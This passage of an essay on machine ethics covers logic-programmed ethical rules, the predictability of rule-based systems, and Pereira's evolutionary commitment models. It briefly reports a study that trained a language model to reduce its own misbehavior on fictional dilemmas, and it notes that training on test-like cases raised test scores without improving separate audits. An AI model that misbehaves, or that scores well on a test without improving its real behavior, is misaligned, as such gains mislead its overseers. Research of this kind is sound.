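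A third answer tells customers that they will become fat without the product. It exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it unethical. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. In plain words, the computer now has two rules:

```
an answer is unethical  ←  no evidence supports it
an answer is unethical  ←  it spreads a false belief
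```

Neither rule mentions exploiting emotions, because the trainer accepted an answer that exploited them. An ethicist who thinks it is wrong to frighten customers into buying can see the omission and correct it, which would be much harder in a neural network. In 2020, Dyoub and colleagues argued for logic programming mainly on the grounds of transparency, and said that ethicists should either write the rules or approve those a computer learns. They also cited an experiment in which people could not work out a concept from the data but could correctly apply the definition that inductive logic programming produced.

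They agree with Pereira and Saptawijaya on transparency, and the 2020 paper describes the pair's systems without repeating the earlier complaint. They disagree with the pair about whether people can write all the detailed rules by hand. The chatbot is only weak evidence for their view, since the experiment used a small set of invented examples and they had not yet tried the system in a real chat.

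Learning also leaves people with much of the work to do by hand. The designers allowed the computer to consider only three conditions: missing evidence, false belief and exploited emotions. A person also had to decide whether each answer spread a false belief, which may be the hardest part of the judgment. The objection to the "intentional" label in the early trolley programs applies here because people supply the conditions, though it is milder because the chatbot learns how those conditions affect the verdict.

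### Predictability and safety

Advocates of stated principles often say that such principles make a machine's behavior more predictable. Tolmeijer and colleagues agree that top-down systems are more predictable because they follow predetermined guidelines. They warn that a system that learns may pick up the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike its training data.

The trolley program always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so people can find out in advance what it will decide. But the prediction depends on those facts, and a self-driving car can get them wrong. A strict rule against hitting people does not protect a pedestrian while the car fails to recognize her as a person. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix recounts that the car's software had alternated between classifying her as a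 vehicle, a person and another object.

A rule-based program also becomes harder to predict as its rules multiply. Anyone can foresee what four lines about a switch will do, but a person would need software to work out the consequences of thousands of rules and exceptions, some added while the program runs. Logic still has an advantage at that scale, because other programs can sometimes prove that a rule-based system meets its specification.

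A predictable program can still be unsafe, because if one of its rules is bad, it applies that rule every time. When the counterfactual test permits the footbridge push because a programmer entered the wrong event as the harm, anyone who works through the code can predict the result, but it is still wrong by the standard the program is supposed to apply. Top-down systems are therefore safer only where people can describe the situation reliably and have checked the rules against varied cases. These conditions are easier to meet in narrow jobs with settled standards than in the dilemmas that made the approach known.

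### Language models

Most of the systems in the 2020 survey relied on logical reasoning, and only about a tenth used learning alone. Language models have since changed what learning systems can do. The models discussed here do well where Pereira's programs struggle, though nobody built them in response to his work. Delphi, which learned from human annotations, takes a description of a case in ordinary English and doesn't need a new program for each one.

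Delphi's weakness is the one LaCroix finds in the Moral Machine. He says a score on a 2020 collection of ethical dilemmas can only measure how people annotate the dilemmas on average, and the same is true of a model that learns to predict annotations. Delphi also has no stated principle that a critic could inspect and reject, as Wright did with double effect.

Training on written principles comes closer to a hybrid. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training it on stories about AIs that behave well.

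People write the principles in this method, as they do in Pereira and Saptawijaya's. An integrity constraint in a logic program is absolute, whereas a principle in a training document only makes some behavior more likely, and researchers have to run the model to find out how much more likely. But the model may apply the principle to situations that nobody described in advance, which a logic program can do only if somebody supplies the facts in the program's vocabulary.

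Kutasov and colleagues also found that training the model directly on cases like those in the test raised its score on that test but not on separate audits. This is an experimental example of the problem with face validity. A system's success on the cases used to shape it is poor evidence of how it will handle other cases, whether the system was trained or a programmer wrote its rules with the survey results at hand.

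A language model could also do some of the work that logic programs now require of people. In a neurosymbolic design, which joins a neural network to explicit rules, the network could turn a description of a scene into facts, and a logic program could then apply the principle to them. This would save labor and keep the principle readable. But the trolley verdicts depended on choices such as which event to enter as the harm, and the network would now make those choices. If it got the facts wrong, the logic program would still apply its rule to them.

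## Joining individual reasoning with the evolution of morality

The programs described so far each model one agent making one decision. Pereira argues that machine ethics also needs a model of how moral norms arise and last in a population. He calls the two subjects the individual realm and the collective realm, and *Programming Machine Ethics* covers both. *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* (2015), by Pereira and Saptawijaya, argues for joining them.

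### Why Pereira wants two models

The argument starts with individual reasoning. A machine that acts morally has to judge which actions are permissible and justify its choice to others, and Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote their logic programs so that it could do both.

They then consider where moral norms came from. They follow Nicolas Baumard, who thinks humans became moral as they came to depend more on mutual help. In his account, people benefited from treating their partners fairly because it attracted better partners. They also draw on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thinks conscience evolved because bands of hunters punished bullies and cheats, which favored people who could restrain themselves. The two accounts conflict, since Baumard denies that punishment was the source of morality and Boehm places it near the beginning. But the argument depends only on their shared claim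 that moral norms lasted because they sustained cooperation.

The next premise is that machines will also act in groups. In *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, a talk he gave in Guimarães, Pereira (2021) expects populations of machines to live among people and one another. He thinks designers should avoid any conflict between a robot's own interests and the community's, but points out that robots from different makers will compete and will therefore need a common morality.

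Pereira names several abilities of individuals that link the two realms: recognizing intentions, making commitments, apologizing and feeling guilt. In his and his colleagues' simulations, these abilities make whole populations more cooperative.

Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether findings about reasoning individuals carry over to evolving populations, and vice versa. For human morality, they think the findings clearly do, because morality involves both groups and thought, and the two evolved together. That joint evolution is a good reason to study both, but it doesn't show that a result about one holds for the other. For artificial agents, they leave open which abilities and circumstances would allow findings to carry over.

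### The commitment model

Pereira's population models use evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread in a population when players copy the more successful ones. One example is the commitment model, which *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) introduced and *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) extended.

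Two players meet once, and each can cooperate by giving up 1 point so that the other gets 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. This is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with nothing when both could have gained.

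The model adds a step before the game. A player can propose an agreement to cooperate, which costs her 0.25 to arrange. If the other player refuses, they do not play and both get 0. If he accepts and then defects, he pays her 4 in compensation. The 2013 paper has five strategies, with these payoffs:

| Strategy | Behavior | Earns against a proposer | A proposer earns against it | Earns against its own kind |
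|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Proposes an agreement and cooperates if the other accepts | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Cooperator | Accepts agreements and always cooperates | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Defector | Refuses agreements and always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | Accepts agreements, then defects | −2 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Free-rider | Cooperates only if somebody else proposes an agreement | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

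When two proposers meet, only one of them pays the 0.25, so each earns 0.875 on average.

The population has 100 players. Now and then a player compares her average earnings with another player's and may copy his strategy. The more he earns relative to her, the more likely she is to copy him. In the 2013 settings, the chance is 50% if they earn the same and about 52.5% if he earns 1 point more. Very rarely, a player switches to a random strategy. The new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next such switch, so the model predicts how much of the time the whole population uses each strategy.

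To find which of two strategies is more likely to displace the other, Han and colleagues add up what each earns against its own kind and against its rival. Suppose the compensation were only 1. Proposers would earn 0.875 from one another and lose 0.25 to fake committers, for a total of 0.625. Fake committers would earn 1 from proposers and 0 from one another, so they would have the advantage. If the compensation were 1.5, the totals would be 1.125 for proposers and 0.5 for fake committers. The break-even point lies between the two:

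```
minimum compensation = cost of cooperating + 3/4 of the cost of arranging the agreement
                     = 1 + 0.75 × 0.25
                     = 1.1875
```

Han and colleagues found that raising the compensation beyond a certain level hardly increases the proposers' share, because only fake committers ever pay it. Once fake committers are losing, the main danger comes from free-riders, who keep their agreements but leave others to pay for arranging them. Whether proposers do better than free-riders depends on the arrangement cost. At a cost of 0.25, proposers total 1.625 points and free-riders 1. If the cost rises above two-thirds of a point, free-riders gain the advantage however large the compensation is. Proposers can raise that limit to 2 points by insisting that the other player share the cost.

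The 2013 paper puts sufficient compensation at roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the *cost* of cooperation, which is what its formula supports. But in *Machine Ethics* (2020), Pereira and António Barata Lopes write that more compensation stops helping once it roughly equals the cost of the agreement plus the *benefit* of cooperation, in a passage quoted in *Pereira book review* (White, 2020). *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) repeats this later version.

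In the example above, the two versions agree if "benefit" means the net gain from mutual cooperation, because that gain and the cost are both 1. But if cooperating gave the other player 5 points instead of 2, the formula would still give 1.1875, while the later wording would imply about 4.25. Anyone setting a real penalty this way should start from the formula.

The formula also assumes that offenders always pay. If some escape, the average compensation matters, as Han and colleagues note. A penalty of 4 is then enough if proposers collect it about 30% of the time, but they must collect a penalty of 1.5 about 80% of the time. Higher compensation is therefore still useful where enforcement is poor.

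Agreements work well in the model but do not bring permanent cooperation. In the 2012 version, which had no free-riders and an arrangement cost of 0.05, the population spent 77% of the time with everybody proposing agreements and 19% with everybody defecting. Plain cooperators can slowly replace proposers because they avoid the arrangement cost. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, until proposers return and displace the defectors.

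The 2013 paper also compares agreements with punishing defectors afterward. At an arrangement cost of about 0.05, a punishment had to be about 14 points to produce as much cooperation as the agreements did. But when agreements are expensive to arrange, punishment works better because it also penalizes the free-riders.

### Whether the simulated players reason

Players in the commitment model do not reason. Each follows a fixed strategy until she copies another. White describes the simulated agents as "logic programmed", but the papers describe payoff tables and a copying rule, with no logic programs. Han and colleagues stressed in 2012 that commitment can spread without higher cognition, empathy or mind reading. That makes the result more general, but it weakens the argument for two realms, because commitment is one of the abilities that Pereira uses to link individual thought to group morality.

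Similarly, in the model of guilt, a guilt-prone player counts her offenses, and when the count passes a threshold she punishes herself and starts to cooperate. Pereira reports that players who do this regardless of their partner's attitude lose out to players without guilt. Cooperation can thrive if guilt-prone players do this only when a partner who has defected also shows guilt.

QUALM uses counterfactuals to tell a means from a side effect, but other models use them for different purposes. In the population model, a player checks the payoff table to see whether she would have earned more by playing differently. In the game above, a cooperator would always find that defecting would have earned her more, so this kind of thinking can increase cooperation only in games with other payoffs.

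Intention recognition is better evidence for the link. Players use a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to estimate from past moves and current signals whether a partner will cooperate. In one version, they propose an agreement only when they are unsure of the partner's intentions. According to Pereira and Saptawijaya, this makes it easier for cooperation to emerge, especially when agreements are costly and cooperation is very beneficial. Here an individual's inference does affect the population, but it predicts what a partner will do and does not judge whether an act is permissible.

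Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge this gap. They call the agents in population studies "rather simple-minded" and say that they have not yet let a strategy evolve by adopting rules from other strategies. They present joining individual reasoning with the evolution of morality largely as a research program. A direct test would give some players a logic program for judging actions, have them interact with players without one, and see which kind of player spreads.

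### Whether a norm that spreads is right

The models measure how often players cooperate, but cooperation is not always good. Pereira and colleagues explain the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual story of two suspects who get six years each if both stay silent and eight each if both confess. Suspects who cooperate shield each other from a longer sentence, and the authors speak of "honour amongst thieves". An agreement with compensation could hold together a price-fixing cartel as well as a charity, because the model includes no outsiders whom the agreement could harm.

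Revenge can also succeed. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) studied agreements that last several rounds. In some of their scenarios, the most successful players cooperate until a partner breaks the agreement and then defect in every remaining round. This may help explain why people want revenge, but a norm's success does not make it right, so the objection in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* to learning morality from behavior applies here too.

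Pereira partly accepts the point. He and his colleagues write that consensus is not a reliable guide to what is right, and that copying popular answers to dilemmas could perpetuate mistakes. This is a marked change from the 2011 chapter, which took majority judgment as its standard. They also expect that applying established theories such as Kant's would make injustices worse. They find bottom-up models more promising, and interpret moral problems in terms of which strategies survive. But survival has much the same weakness as consensus, since a strategy survives in these models because players copy it.

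Pereira could give a better reply using the view of morality that he and Saptawijaya take from Baumard. On that view, moral behavior aims to respect everyone's interests fairly. It is a form of contractualism, which holds that principles are justified if nobody could reasonably reject them. The commitment model fits this view quite well, because nobody pays compensation unless they have accepted the agreement.

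The fit depends on the players being equals who can refuse an agreement. Boehm thinks the most dangerous free-riders in human prehistory were bullies who took what they wanted, and Pereira and Saptawijaya report his complaint that mathematical models of altruism had ignored them. Unfair agreements could spread because players who are in no position to refuse might accept them.

Pereira's position in his 2021 talk is more modest and easier to defend. He says that people do not yet understand their own morality well enough to program it in general, and recommends starting with well-defined norms for particular places, such as hospitals, libraries and nursing homes. Meanwhile, computer models would make ethical theories precise and let researchers test them. Researchers could use the simulations to see whether a norm would last among competing machines, but people would still have to decide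 whether they want it.

### The reception of the population models

White, a philosopher at the University of Twente, gave this side of Pereira's work its most favorable reception in his review of *Machine Ethics*. He compares the simulations to a telescope that shows what might happen if a society adopted certain rules and institutions, and hopes they can guide changes that take generations. White was a sympathetic reader, having co-edited the volume that contained the two-realms chapter. His comparison is also generous, because a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. The dispute over "cost" and "benefit" shows how easily a policy lesson can depart from the result it is based on.

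White also notes that the book contains "surprisingly little mention" of the programs. The book takes the research results as given and applies them to social problems such as automation and inequality, so readers cannot use it to check the models.

White's main criticism is that Pereira and Lopes miss that religions are themselves technologies. People invented them, he argues, to direct a population toward a common good, with guilt as one of the tools. The guilt model partly supports this, because guilt benefits an agent in that model only when its partners show it too, and a shared religion is one way to get people to do so. If old religions no longer serve this purpose, as he suspects, something else must, and a model with fixed payoffs cannot represent how a society would build it.

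Specialists in machine ethics have paid less attention to the collective realm. The criticisms by Wright, the Paris group, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord all concern the logic programs. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not assess the collective realm because their survey excluded books and simulations of how ethics emerges. These exclusions make sense for a survey of machines that make ethical decisions. Their example of an excluded simulation used an evolutionary algorithm "without any validation". As for validation, the 2013 results come from equations and simulations, though Pereira and Saptawijaya say experimental data support a related model of larger groups.

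Researchers who study cooperation have extended the commitment model. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) applies it to coordination games, where fake committers matter less because breaking an agreement no longer brings the extra payoff. *Words are not Wind* (2023) adds reputation, which the earlier papers had set aside. Cooperation evolved in almost all cases where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the agreement. It was somewhat less common when the benefit was very high and the cost of arranging an agreement very low, because several kinds of defector could then spread.

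*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2024) credits Han's work with showing that commitments improve outcomes in group dilemmas, but raises a practical difficulty with contracts over joint actions. An agent would have to specify which contracts it would enter for every possible joint action in every situation. The commitment model avoids this because its players have only one thing to agree on. Robots on a hospital ward would have many things to agree on, and someone would have to describe them all, much as someone has to write the rules and exceptions for a logic program.
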